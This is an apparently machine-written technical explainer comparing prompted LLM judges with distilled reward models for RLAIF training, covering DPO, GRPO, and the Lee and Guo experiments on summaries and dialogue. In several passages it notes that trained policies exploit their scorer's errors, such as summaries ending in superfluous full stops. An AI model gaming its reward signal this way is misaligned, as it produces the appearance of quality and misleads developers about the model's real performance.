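# Prompted judges versus distilled reward models: what happens when policies are trained both ways

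## Two ways to turn a language model's judgment into a reward

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) over a very large body of text. They then fine-tune it on prompts paired with good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. Reward training comes later. The model writes its own answers, a scorer gives each answer a number or picks the better of two, and an algorithm changes the model's weights to make well-scored answers more probable. A program can do the scoring when correctness is checkable, as in math problems with known answers or code with a test suite. No program can compute how good a summary or a piece of advice is, so those scores have to come from human judgment or from a language model that stands in for it.

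Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older method, starts from people's comparisons of pairs of answers, which are expensive to collect. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) has a language model make the comparisons instead. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) estimated that this would cut the price of labelling by more than nine-tenths. In standard RLAIF, the language model's comparisons are used to train a second model, which then supplies the reward. Lee and colleagues also introduced direct RLAIF, which drops the second model and takes the reward directly from the language model that judges the answers.

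Every experiment that compares prompted judges with distilled reward models has the same four parts. The policy is the language model being trained, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a policy with weights $\theta$ assigns to answer $y$ for prompt $x$. The supervised baseline is the policy after supervised fine-tuning but before any training on rewards. It is the starting point and usually also the point of comparison. The scorer is either a prompted judge, which is an off-the-shelf language model given scoring instructions but no training for the job, or a distilled reward model, which has learned to reproduce a judge's labels. The update is the algorithm that converts scores into weight changes.

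### The distilled route

For each prompt, the experimenters sample two answers, usually from the supervised baseline, and give both to the judge with a description of the task. Lee and colleagues ended the judge's prompt with "Preferred Response=", took the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the next token, and normalised them to sum to one. A judge's choice can depend on which answer comes first, so they ran every pair again in reverse order and averaged the results. The result, for example 0.6 for one answer and 0.4 for the other, is a soft label, which records the strength of the preference as well as its direction.

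The labels then train a scalar reward model, a network that outputs one number $r_\phi(x, y)$ for an answer and no text. Developers often build it from the supervised baseline by adding a linear layer on top, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe in *Direct Preference Optimization*. To connect single numbers with labels on pairs they use the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons:

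$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_\phi(x,y_1)}}{e^{r_\phi(x,y_1)} + e^{r_\phi(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_1) - r_\phi(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If each pair has a plain winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$, training minimises the negative log-probability of the observed winners:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\log\Big(1 + e^{\,r_\phi(x,y_l) - r_\phi(x,y_w)}\Big)\Big]$$

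With a soft label that gives $y_1$ probability $p$, and with $\Delta = r_\phi(x,y_1) - r_\phi(x,y_2)$, the loss becomes a cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[p \log \sigma(\Delta) + (1-p)\log \sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

The soft-label loss on a pair is lowest when $\sigma(\Delta) = p$, so the target gap $\Delta$ is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41, for a label of 0.6 and about 2.2 for a label of 0.9. With a hard label, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so a narrow preference affects the reward model as much as an overwhelming one.

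Both losses depend only on the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt. Adding a quantity that depends only on the prompt to each score therefore leaves both losses unchanged, and Rafailov and colleagues proved that it also leaves the optimal policy unchanged. So if an answer to one prompt scores 3 and an answer to another scores 2, the scores don't show which answer is better.

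Reinforcement learning comes last, with the reward model as scorer. In its usual form the objective is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}\big)$$

where the KL (Kullback-Leibler) term measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the supervised baseline, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The penalty keeps the policy near answers on which the reward model is accurate. The simplest update, REINFORCE, samples an answer and raises its log-probability in proportion to its reward, usually after subtracting a reference value. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) also limits how far a single update can carry the policy.

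Lee and colleagues note that training a reward model on AI labels is a form of distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's outputs. Once the labelling ends, the judge is no longer used, however long the policy trains.

### The direct route

Direct RLAIF dispenses with the preference pairs and the second model. Each answer that the policy samples during reinforcement learning goes into a rating prompt. For summaries, Lee and colleagues wrote a prompt that cast the judge as an expert rater, supplied the original post and the summary, and requested a score from 1 (awful) to 10 (perfect). They then computed the likelihood of each of the ten possible scores, normalised these to a distribution $P(i \mid y, x)$, and took the mean:

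$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid y, x)$$

A final step rescales $s$ to the range from −1 to 1. Suppose the judge puts probability 0.5 on a rating of 7, 0.3 on 8 and 0.2 on 9. The mean is 3.5 + 2.4 + 1.8 = 7.7. A linear rescaling that sends 1 to −1 and 10 to 1 subtracts 5.5 and divides by 4.5, which gives a reward of about 0.49. This reward replaces $r_\phi(x,y)$ in the objective above. If the judge gives another answer to the same prompt probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 on the same ratings, the mean is 7.9 and the reward is about 0.53. The most likely rating is 7 for both answers, so a judge that wrote down only that rating would have scored them the same.

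### Online DPO and GRPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward in the loss. Rafailov and colleagues derived it from the objective of the distilled route, whose best policy has a closed form: the reference model's probabilities times $e^{r/\beta}$, renormalised. Solving for $r$ yields $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and this term cancels when Bradley-Terry takes the difference of two rewards. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

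$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\log\Big(1 + e^{-\beta\,(h_w - h_l)}\Big)\Big], \qquad h_i = \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i \mid x)$$

Here $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the log-ratios of the preferred and the rejected answer, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference, normally the supervised baseline. The gradient raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, and it gives more weight to pairs that the policy is further from ranking correctly. When training starts, the policy equals the reference, so both log-ratios are zero and every pair gets half the maximum weight.

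Ordinary DPO learns from a dataset collected beforehand, often from other models' answers. Online DPO samples two answers from the current policy at each step, gets a preference between them, applies the loss to that pair and repeats. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the version in which a prompted judge supplies the preference. The algorithm treats the sampled answers and the judge's choice as fixed data, so gradients flow only through the loss. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a closely related method, iterative DPO, in which the labeller may be a trained reward model, a prompted judge or the policy itself under a suitable prompt. Online DPO can therefore use either a prompted judge or a reward model to pick the better of two answers, with the same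 loss.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples a group of answers to each prompt, gives each answer a numerical score $r_i$, and converts the score into an advantage $(r_i - \mu)/s$, where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. Training makes answers above the group mean more probable and those below it less probable. PPO needs an extra trained model to estimate this baseline, as Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) explain in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*. Ratings of 7, 7, 8 and 9 have mean 7.75 and standard deviation 0.83, so the advantages are −0.90, −0.90, 0.30 and 1.51. Rescaling the ratings linearly to the range from −1 to 1 would not change these advantages.

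### Generative reward models

A generative reward model falls between a prompted judge and a scalar reward model because it writes its verdict as text, as a judge does, but has been fine-tuned for judging. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward models, also counts general-purpose models given a judging prompt as generative reward models. But the experiments depend on whether the scorer was trained to judge, so a model without that training is better called a prompted judge.

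In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained both common kinds of generative reward model. The answer-only models output a single letter, A or B, and learned by supervised fine-tuning on labelled pairs. The thinking models write out reasoning before the letter. They learned by GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise, so they needed no example reasoning to copy. All the labels came from a larger model the researchers had trained earlier. Both kinds are therefore distilled in the same sense as a scalar reward model, even though their output looks like a judge's. They differ in output format and training objective, and Raychev and colleagues caution that the study compares two training recipes and does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

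### Why the routes could give different policies

One reason Lee and colleagues gave for removing the reward model is that it goes stale during training. It learns from answers that the initial policy wrote. As reinforcement learning changes the policy, the policy's answers drift away from that training set, and the reward model's scores become less reliable. Guo and colleagues distinguish this drift, which grows with every update, from a mismatch that exists from the start if another model wrote the training answers. Retraining the reward model on answers from the current policy would fix both problems but make the pipeline slower and more complicated.

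Evidence that fixed reward models become unreliable when policies are optimized against them predates direct RLAIF. Wang and colleagues describe a test in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic split their human preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained policies against one model while scoring them with the other. The two scores agreed early on but diverged at high reward, where the reward model used in training overrated the policy. Larger reward models were more robust. The test is only partial evidence about staleness, because a policy can exploit the quirks of any frozen scorer, including a prompted judge. The argument for the judge is its breadth, since nobody fitted it to a narrow set of early answers. If staleness explains the difference between the two methods, the gap between them should widen as training continues and shrink when experimenters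 refresh the reward model.

Distillation also loses information. Lee and colleagues trained small reward models on the labels of a much larger judge, and a small network may be unable to reproduce distinctions that the large one draws. But distillation makes a large judge more affordable, because the size of the preference dataset fixes the number of judge calls. The direct route calls the judge for every sampled answer, and Guo and colleagues needed about 2,000 steps, or roughly 256,000 samples, before a policy's behaviour visibly changed. On the same budget, the choice may therefore be between a reward model distilled from a large judge and a small judge used directly.

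A distilled reward model can also be more consistent than the judge that trained it. Lee and colleagues found that when two answers swapped places, the largest judge from Google's PaLM 2 family still picked the same position for 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so for 56%. A scalar reward model scores one answer at a time, so it can't favour a position. It also puts all answers to a prompt on a single scale, so it can't reproduce a judge's preference for A over B, B over C and C over A. Random errors in the judge's labels partly cancel over tens of thousands of training pairs, but consistent errors survive, so a judge that favours long answers will produce a reward model that does too. By this argument, distillation should help most when the judge is small and erratic, and least when it is strong.

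A judge that scores answers in whole numbers from 1 to 10 will often give two answers the same score, whereas a scalar reward model almost never does. Under GRPO, a group with identical scores has zero advantage and gives the policy nothing to learn from, and Wang and colleagues list several systems that filter out such groups. Near-ties are a problem too, because dividing by the standard deviation can make a judge's noise affect the update as much as a real difference in quality. Ratings of 7.70, 7.71, 7.72 and 7.73 yield the same advantages as 1, 4, 7 and 10. Pairwise comparisons can also end in a tie, when the two orderings of a pair produce opposite verdicts, and Raychev and colleagues discarded such pairs.

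The judge also has a different task in each form of RLAIF. It compares two answers in the standard form and rates one in the direct form. *UniCreative* (2026), a paper on training models for creative writing, argues that comparison is better because an absolute score such as 8 out of 10 is ambiguous without a fixed reference. GRPO reduces this problem by subtracting the group mean, which removes any generosity or severity that applies to a whole prompt, but it cannot correct ratings that put the answers in the wrong order. An experiment that moves from distilled comparisons to live ratings changes both the judge's task and whether its judgments are distilled, so the result alone cannot show how much each change contributed.

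### What a clean comparison holds fixed

Two measures recur in the experiments, one for the scorer and one for the policy. Labeller accuracy is the share of pairs in a fixed set on which the judge's preference matches the human one:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} \mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_j P^{\mathrm{AI}}_{i,j} = p^{\mathrm{H}}_i\Big]$$

$D$ is the number of pairs, $P^{\mathrm{AI}}_{i,j}$ is the judge's probability for answer $j$ of pair $i$, and $p^{\mathrm{H}}_i$ is the answer that the human annotator chose. A soft label of 0.6 counts the same as one of 0.99. Win rate is the share of comparisons in which an evaluator prefers one policy's answer to another's, with 50% meaning no overall preference. The evaluator may be a person, another model, or a reference judge, which is a stronger model whose verdicts the experiment treats as the truth. High accuracy need not bring a high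 win rate, because the set of pairs is fixed while the policy changes. Raychev and colleagues found that the more accurate of two judges often trained the worse policy.

To attribute a difference in win rate to the route itself, an experiment has to keep seven other things the same:

- The judge. If one model labels the pairs and another rates the live answers, the experiment compares two judges.
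- Judge size. Even within one model family, the cost of live scoring tempts experimenters to use a smaller judge on the direct route.
- The prompt, including its description of a good answer and any request for reasoning before the verdict.
- The scoring format. A pairwise prompt and a rating prompt cannot match word for word, but experimenters can train the reward model on ratings by regression, or have both scorers choose between pairs and use online DPO.
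- The training algorithm. Online DPO with a live judge against REINFORCE with a reward model tests the update as much as the scorer.
- The training budget, in policy updates and in the rule for choosing which checkpoint to evaluate. Policies can peak and then decline, so the leader at one step may trail at another.
- The evaluator, which should also differ from the judge that supplied the reward. Otherwise a policy that has learned to exploit the judge's errors will collect credit for them a second time.

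## Summaries and dialogue rated by people

Lee and colleagues ran the first experiment that trained language policies with both kinds of reward and had people judge the results. They released it in 2023 and published it in 2024 at ICML, a machine learning conference. All of its models came from PaLM 2, a family that Google launched in May 2023. Google closed its PaLM API on 15 August 2024, and Google's *Model versions and lifecycle* lists the family's text model, text-bison, as retired, so outsiders can no longer rerun the experiment. Current judges are also far more capable than the ones it used. The experiment is still worth studying closely because two of its policies had the same judge and the same training algorithm, and people compared their answers side by side.

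### The policies and their rewards

Every policy started from PaLM 2 Extra-Small (XS), the smallest model in the study. For summaries, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned it for one epoch (one pass through the data) on Reddit TL;DR, a set of about 123,000 posts from the forum Reddit with a short summary of each. This was the supervised baseline. The reward models were also XS models, but they learned from a second dataset of 92,000 pairs of summaries, each with a human preference. OpenAI researchers had collected it for Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. From these materials Lee and colleagues built four rewards for the summarization task:

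- RLHF, with a reward model trained on OpenAI's human labels.
- Distilled RLAIF with a large judge. PaLM 2 Large relabelled the same pairs, and a reward model learned from its labels.
- Distilled RLAIF with an XS judge, in which an instruction-tuned PaLM 2 XS did the labelling. Lee and colleagues call this same-size RLAIF, because judge and policy have equally many parameters.
- Direct RLAIF, with the same instruction-tuned XS model as the live judge.

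All four used the same reinforcement learning algorithm, REINFORCE with a KL penalty. A value model, a second network that learns what reward to expect, supplied the baseline subtracted from each reward. The penalty had weight $\beta = 0.05$ and the reward $1-\beta$, so a unit of divergence lowered the objective by one-nineteenth as much as a unit of reward raised it, which left the policy room to change. Training ran for eight passes over the posts, or roughly 930,000 sampled summaries.

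The direct run used the small judge because it needed 930,000 verdicts, and Lee and colleagues considered a large judge too expensive for that many. Labelling the preference data takes at most 184,000 verdicts (92,000 pairs, each judged in both orders). A judge no bigger than the reward model it replaces costs about as much to run on each answer, so at XS size the direct route adds little expense and avoids the labelling.

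### How people rated the answers

Raters saw a post or conversation from the test data with answers from several policies, and ranked the answers from best to worst without ties. Lee and colleagues derived the win rates from these rankings. The whole study used about 2,000 such items with around three answers each, and three people ranked every item.

To measure how far the three people agreed, Lee and colleagues used Kendall's $W$, which adds up the ranks that each answer received and measures how widely the totals spread. For three raters and three answers the formula reduces to

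$$W = \frac{1}{18}\sum_{j=1}^{3} (R_j - 6)^2$$

where $R_j$ is the rank total of answer $j$ and 6 is the average total. If all three raters give the same order, the totals are 3, 6 and 9, and $W$ is 1. If two agree and the third swaps a pair of neighbours, $W$ is 0.78, and random rankings average 0.33. Lee and colleagues obtained values between 0.6 and 0.7. Their raters agreed much more than chance would produce, but often differed on close calls. Random disagreement of this sort pulls win rates towards 50%, so the true gaps between policies may be somewhat wider than the measured ones.

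Reinforcement learning produces a series of checkpoints, or saved copies of the policy, so Lee and colleagues also had to choose which checkpoint of each policy the raters would see. They shortlisted four that earned high reward on validation prompts. They then had an off-the-shelf language model compare each one's answers with the baseline's, read about a dozen examples themselves, and chose the checkpoint that did best in both checks. A language model's judgments therefore helped determine which answers people rated.

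This procedure may have helped the distilled policies more than the direct one. A prompted language model was an independent check on checkpoints that had learned to exploit the reward model, but it could have similar blind spots to the prompted judge that other checkpoints had learned to exploit. The RLHF and RLAIF policies had also learned to end summaries with superfluous full stops and spaces, possibly because these earned reward. Lee and colleagues removed them before the rating, so the raters did not see this possible sign of exploitation.

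### Win rates on summaries

The table gives each policy's win rate against the supervised baseline, first from the raters' raw choices and then with the length adjustment explained below.

| Policy | Win rate against the baseline | Length-adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Direct RLAIF, XS judge | 74% | 65% |
| Distilled RLAIF, XS judge | 68% | 59% |
| Distilled RLAIF, large judge | 71% | 59% |
| RLHF | 73% | 61% |

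With the same XS judge, direct RLAIF beat the baseline 74% of the time and distilled RLAIF 68%, a statistically significant difference. When raters compared the two policies' summaries side by side, they preferred the direct one 60% of the time, or 56% after adjustment for length. These head-to-head results are consistent with the win rates against the baseline. Under the Bradley-Terry model, win rates of 74% and 68% against a common opponent correspond to odds of 2.85 and 2.13, whose ratio implies a head-to-head win rate of 57%. The length-adjusted win rates of 65% and 59% imply 56%, matching the adjusted figure Lee and colleagues report.

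The head-to-head result is the most reliable of these numbers, because win rates against the baseline varied between experiments even when the recipe stayed the same. RLHF beat the baseline 73% of the time in the main experiment (61% adjusted) and 74% in a later one on mixing human and AI labels (67% adjusted). Distilled RLAIF with the large judge and the default prompt beat it 71% of the time in the main experiment (59% adjusted) and 67% in an experiment on prompts (63% adjusted). Two measurements of nominally the same policy can therefore differ by four raw points or six adjusted points. Given that variation, direct RLAIF and RLHF are indistinguishable on summaries, and Lee and colleagues did not compare them head to head.

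Even the head-to-head result rests on a modest sample. The 2,000 items covered at least six sets of comparisons, or about 330 each if split equally. With 330 posts, a 60% win rate has a standard error of 2.7 points, so it is well above 50%. The adjusted 56% is only slightly more than two standard errors above 50%, and that calculation ignores uncertainty in the adjustment.

### The length adjustment

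Reinforcement learning made the summaries longer. They averaged 164 characters for the distilled RLAIF policy with the large judge and 161 for the RLHF policy, compared with 132 for the baseline. People often prefer longer answers, so length alone could explain some of the trained policies' success.

To estimate how much, Lee and colleagues adapted a method from Stiennon and colleagues. For policies A and B, they fitted a logistic regression to the raters' choices with one input, the ratio $\rho$ of the length of A's answer to the length of B's:

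$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \sigma(a + b\rho), \qquad \text{length-adjusted win rate} = \sigma(a + b)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula, and the fitted numbers $a$ and $b$ measure A's general advantage and the effect of length. Setting $\rho$ to 1 gives the model's prediction for two answers of equal length. Stiennon and colleagues had fitted a single regression to all their human comparisons, using each policy's identity and the logarithm of the length ratio as inputs. The logarithm puts an answer twice as long and an answer half as long at equal distances on either side of 0, the value for equal lengths. Lee and colleagues used the raw ratio, which puts the first twice as far from 1 as the second.

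The adjustment removed a large part of every policy's lead. Against the baseline, direct RLAIF's win rate fell from 74% to 65%, and that of distilled RLAIF with the XS judge fell from 68% to 59%. Direct RLAIF still beat distilled RLAIF head to head, but its win rate fell from 60% to 56%. Lee and colleagues also tested the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, where neither RLHF nor RLAIF showed a meaningful improvement after the adjustment.

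Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if the regression has learned the true relation between length and preference. They suggest that it would be more principled to train the policies with an extra loss that keeps their answers similar in length. A regression also can't distinguish padding from content. One of their examples is a post by a teenager who bought a computer for 5,000 kroner and a monitor for about 2,000, and whose mother demanded that the computer go back. The baseline's summary covers the purchase, the mother's anger and her demand. The RLHF summary adds both prices and the mother's rule about large purchases, which make it longer and more informative. The RLAIF summary adds that some of the money came from a shared family card, but it gives the price of the computer as 7,000 kroner, the cost of both items. Adjusting for length discounts the useful details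 in the longer summaries along with any padding, and doesn't correct for the wrong price.

A correction for length can also be too small. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers compared legal documents that a language model had written at three levels of quality. Twelve of the lawyers later judged 300 of their pairs again, after the researchers had regenerated the weaker document to make it longer than the better one. Preference for the better document dropped from 70.3% to 43.7%. A regression on the original lengths would have revealed little of this, because the lawyers chose the better document about as often in the quarter of pairs with the smallest length gaps (64.0%) as in the quarter with the largest (65.7%). In almost all the original pairs the better document was also the longer one, so the data gave no way to separate the effects of quality and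 length.

Yang and colleagues caution that their experiment doesn't isolate length bias either, since longer documents may contain more useful analysis and regeneration may have changed quality in other ways. Legal documents are also far longer than summaries of about 25 words. But the problem comes from the method, because Lee and colleagues fitted their regression to lengths that the policies had chosen. The true win rate between direct and distilled RLAIF at equal length could therefore be above or below 56%.

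### Helpful dialogue

The second task used preference data from Anthropic, with more than 40,000 training examples. Each example is a conversation between a person and an assistant with two possible replies, one of which a human annotator marked as more helpful and honest. Lee and colleagues did no task-specific fine-tuning here, so their baseline was an instruction-tuned PaLM 2 XS.

Lee and colleagues reported in their conference slides that direct RLAIF won 66% of comparisons against that baseline and distilled RLAIF won 63%. They never compared the two policies head to head. PaLM 2 Large had labelled the pairs for the distilled policy, while a smaller XS judge supplied the direct reward. If a bigger judge gives a better reward, this put direct RLAIF at a disadvantage. But the three-point difference is smaller than the differences between repeated measurements on summaries, and with about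 330 conversations for each policy it would be less than one standard error. The dialogue result is therefore compatible with a small advantage for either method or no difference.

The direct dialogue run is better evidence on whether a model can improve by training on its own ratings, because an instruction-tuned PaLM 2 XS was both the baseline and the judge. In their conference abstract, Lee and colleagues report gains over the baseline even in this case, where the judge is the same checkpoint the policy started from.

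RLHF won 64% of comparisons with the baseline on this task, and raters were almost evenly split between RLHF and distilled RLAIF, preferring RLAIF 52% of the time. Adjusting for length lowered both policies' win rates against the baseline to 61%, a smaller effect than for summaries. The policies had similar win rates even though their reward models clearly differed in accuracy. The reward model trained on human labels agreed with held-out human preferences on 76.0% of dialogue pairs, and the one trained on the large judge's labels agreed on 67.8%. The pattern was the same for summaries, where agreement was 79.3% with human labels and 74.2% with AI labels, and the policies' win rates were 73% and 71%. On harmlessness, a third task where direct RLAIF was not run, the reward model trained on AI labels was again less accurate, but people rated 88% of the distilled policy's replies harmless, compared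 with 76% for RLHF and 64% for the baseline.

### Explanations for the direct policy's lead

Lee and colleagues suggested that removing the reward model lets information pass directly from the judge to the policy. If distillation lost information that matters to people, the reward model should agree with them less often than its judge does. On summaries it seems to have agreed with them more often. The XS judge matched the human choice on 62.7% of pairs, and the reward model trained on its labels matched it on 66.4%. The two sets of pairs differ, but the judge's were probably easier, because Lee and colleagues had kept only pairs on which the human annotators were confident. The reward model could do better than its judge partly because random errors cancel over many labels, and partly because it began as a copy of the supervised baseline, which had already learned from Reddit summaries.

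These figures make it unlikely that the distilled policy lost simply because its reward model was a poor copy of the judge. They are not decisive, though, because in another of the study's experiments people preferred the policy trained with the less accurate of two reward models.

This test does not rule out the other explanation, staleness, because the held-out pairs contained none of the summaries that the policy wrote during training. The reward model was probably unreliable on those summaries. OpenAI's models, not PaLM 2, had written most of the summaries in the preference pairs, so the reward model was scoring unfamiliar text from the first step of reinforcement learning. The policy then drifted further from the preference data over 930,000 samples.

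Other work on similar tasks supports the idea that a fixed reward model holds a policy back. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a method that retrains the reward model as the policy changes. It had a higher win rate than ordinary PPO on both summarization and chatbot tasks, for both model families in the main comparison, Pythia and Qwen 2.5. That experiment had no prompted judge, so it does not show whether using one would avoid the problem. Lee and colleagues did not test whether their reward model became less reliable as the policy changed, since they had people rate only one checkpoint from each run and did not retrain the reward model partway through.

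The two XS policies also differed in the judge's prompt and use of reasoning, although Lee and colleagues describe the reward model as the sole difference. The judge that labelled pairs for the distilled policy received a detailed prompt defining coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, and wrote out its reasoning before choosing between two summaries. The judge in the direct run received only the short rating instruction and gave its score without reasoning.

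Asking a small judge to rate one summary at a time, instead of comparing two, could matter a great deal. PaLM 2 XS often chose whichever summary came second. Averaging over the two orders then gives a soft label near 0.5, which teaches the reward model almost nothing about the pair. Rating a single summary avoids this bias. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, compared the two formats for ten judges on samples of the same Reddit and Anthropic data, counting the higher-rated answer of each pair as the judge's choice. Ratings matched human preferences more often than pairwise verdicts did for every judge on both tasks. On summaries, the advantage ranged from 0.2 points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to nearly 16 for the 70-billion-parameter version. PaLM 2 was not among the judges, so the size of the effect in the earlier study is unknown, but the rating format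 alone could account for some of the direct policy's lead.

Reward scale is another possible cause. Lee and colleagues confined the direct score to the range from −1 to 1, whereas a scalar reward model's outputs are unbounded. They report a single value of $\beta$ for the KL penalty. Unless they also rescaled the reward model's outputs, the same penalty could have held one policy closer to the baseline than the other, and that difference can affect the length and quality of their outputs.

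A run of direct RLAIF with PaLM 2 Large would have helped to separate these explanations. The large judge had much less position bias than the XS judge and was far more accurate on pairs, at 78.0%, but the policies trained on the two judges' distilled labels had the same adjusted win rate against the baseline, 59%. If the reward model was the bottleneck, the gap between the direct and distilled policies should have been wider with the large judge than with the XS judge. If direct RLAIF helped mainly by avoiding pairwise comparisons that a weak judge made badly, the gap should have been narrower.

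## A live judge or a fixed reward model labelling the policy's own answers

Lee and colleagues kept PaLM 2 Large out of the reinforcement learning loop because of its cost. In early 2024, Guo and colleagues used it in the loop, with the same model family, datasets and training recipe. Their judge chose between two answers instead of rating one, and they trained the policy with DPO instead of REINFORCE. They also trained a second policy with the same DPO updates, using the distilled reward model to label the answers, so the two policies differ in little except the scorer.

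### Online AI feedback, step by step

Guo and colleagues call their method online AI feedback. The policy is PaLM 2 XS after supervised fine-tuning, and the judge is PaLM 2 Large. One training step has four parts:

1. The policy writes two answers to each of 128 prompts, with some randomness in its word choice so that the two answers differ.
2. The judge receives the prompt, both answers and a detailed definition of quality. As in standard RLAIF, the algorithm averages its verdicts over both orders of the pair.
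3. The answer with the higher average becomes the preferred one, and the other becomes the rejected one.
4. The DPO loss on these pairs updates the policy, with the supervised baseline as the reference and $\beta = 0.1$.

Each training step starts with new answers from the current policy. Guo and colleagues followed their summarization runs for about 12,000 steps. At 128 pairs a step, with each pair judged in both orders, that takes about 3 million judge calls, roughly 17 times as many as Lee and colleagues needed to label their whole preference dataset.

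In this algorithm the policy's weights $\theta$ affect the loss in two ways, because they determine both which answers the policy samples and how probable the policy considers them. With $\ell$ as the DPO loss on one pair, the full gradient of the expected loss is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[\ell] = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \ell\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\ell \;\nabla_\theta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x)\big)\big]$$

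Guo and colleagues keep only the first term, in which the sampled answers and the judge's verdict are fixed data. The second term would push the policy to write pairs on which its loss is already low, whether or not the answers are good. Without it, each step is an ordinary DPO update on a very small, fresh dataset.

### What people preferred

Guo and colleagues compared four policies on Reddit summaries: online DPO with the live judge, offline DPO trained on OpenAI's human labels, RLHF, and RLAIF with a reward model distilled from PaLM 2 Large. Three raters scored each summary from 1 to 5 and picked the best of the four.

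| Policy | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Online DPO, live judge | 58% |
| Offline DPO, human labels | 7% |
| RLHF | 6% |
| RLAIF | 3% |
| Tie | 26% |

RLHF and RLAIF policies often write similar summaries, so they may take first places from each other. RLAIF's 3% share of first places therefore does not mean that it would lose 97% of comparisons with online DPO alone. On the five-point quality scale, online DPO averaged 3.95, about half a point above offline DPO at 3.46 and RLHF at 3.38.

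The four-way comparison probably used a small sample. In a separate head-to-head comparison of online and offline DPO on summaries, Guo and colleagues report 63.74% wins, 28.57% ties and 7.69% losses, which matches 58, 26 and 7 out of 91 comparisons. The whole-number percentages in the four-way comparison suggest about 100 posts. At that size, online DPO's lead is far too large for chance to explain, but the order of the other three policies could easily be due to chance.

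The four-way result still can't show that a live judge gives a better reward than a distilled model. Guo and colleagues argue that only the learning procedures differ between online DPO and RLAIF, since PaLM 2 Large supplies the feedback for both. But in RLAIF, a reward model trained to imitate PaLM 2 Large scored the policy's summaries, not PaLM 2 Large itself, and the policy learned through REINFORCE instead of DPO. Online DPO's win over RLAIF could therefore come from the change of scorer, the change of algorithm, or both.

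The comparison with offline DPO also changes both the labeller and the source of the summaries, because the offline policy learned from people's labels on other models' summaries. The offline policy's win rate against the baseline, as judged by Google's Gemini Pro, dropped sharply after about 3,500 steps, while that of online DPO kept rising. When Guo and colleagues replaced DPO with two related losses, IPO and SLiC, people also preferred online training, which won 65% and 71% of comparisons against the offline versions. Training on fresh answers clearly helped, but a reward model can label fresh answers too.

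### The same loss with two labellers

To separate the scorer from the algorithm, Guo and colleagues trained another online DPO policy whose pairs were labelled by the reward model from their RLAIF run. This policy beat RLAIF, but won less than 30% of comparisons with the live-judge policy, according to Gemini Pro. The three policies fill three cells of a two-by-two design:

| Scorer | Online DPO | REINFORCE |
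|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Large, live | strongest policy | not run |
| Reward model distilled from PaLM 2 Large | beat RLAIF, lost to the live judge | standard RLAIF |

The two runs in the online DPO column used the same loss, starting policy and original teacher. In both, the current policy wrote the pairs, so the runs differed only in which answer was labelled "preferred". Online DPO also ignores the size of the preference, which removes the difference in reward scale that complicated Lee and colleagues' experiment.

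Gemini Pro preferred the online DPO policy trained with a live judge to standard RLAIF 82% of the time, which corresponds to odds of 4.7. That policy's win rate over the reward-model version was at least 70%, or odds of at least 2.3. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the reward-model version would beat RLAIF at most 67% of the time, or with odds of at most 2.0. By this rough calculation, the change of scorer accounts for at least 55% of online DPO's lead on a logarithmic scale, where the two effects add, and the change of algorithm accounts for the rest.

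The measured difference in labelling accuracy seems too small to explain this result. On summaries, Lee and colleagues' large judge was slightly more accurate than the reward model trained on its labels (78.0% against 74.2%). At the start of DPO training every pair has the same weight, so a wrong label exactly reverses the correct update. If a labeller errs at random with probability $\varepsilon$, the average update shrinks by a factor of $1 - 2\varepsilon$, which is 0.56 for the judge and 0.48 for the reward model. Random errors at these rates would make learning from the reward model about a seventh slower than learning from the judge. The observed gap is much larger, which suggests that the reward model either made more mistakes on the policy's own summaries or made consistent ones that the policy learned to exploit.

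Guo and colleagues attribute the gap to the reward model staying fixed while the policy changed. They checked that summaries from different models differ, and found that GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI model, gave much lower probability to PaLM 2 Small's summaries than to its own. But this doesn't show that a reward model is less accurate on unfamiliar summaries.

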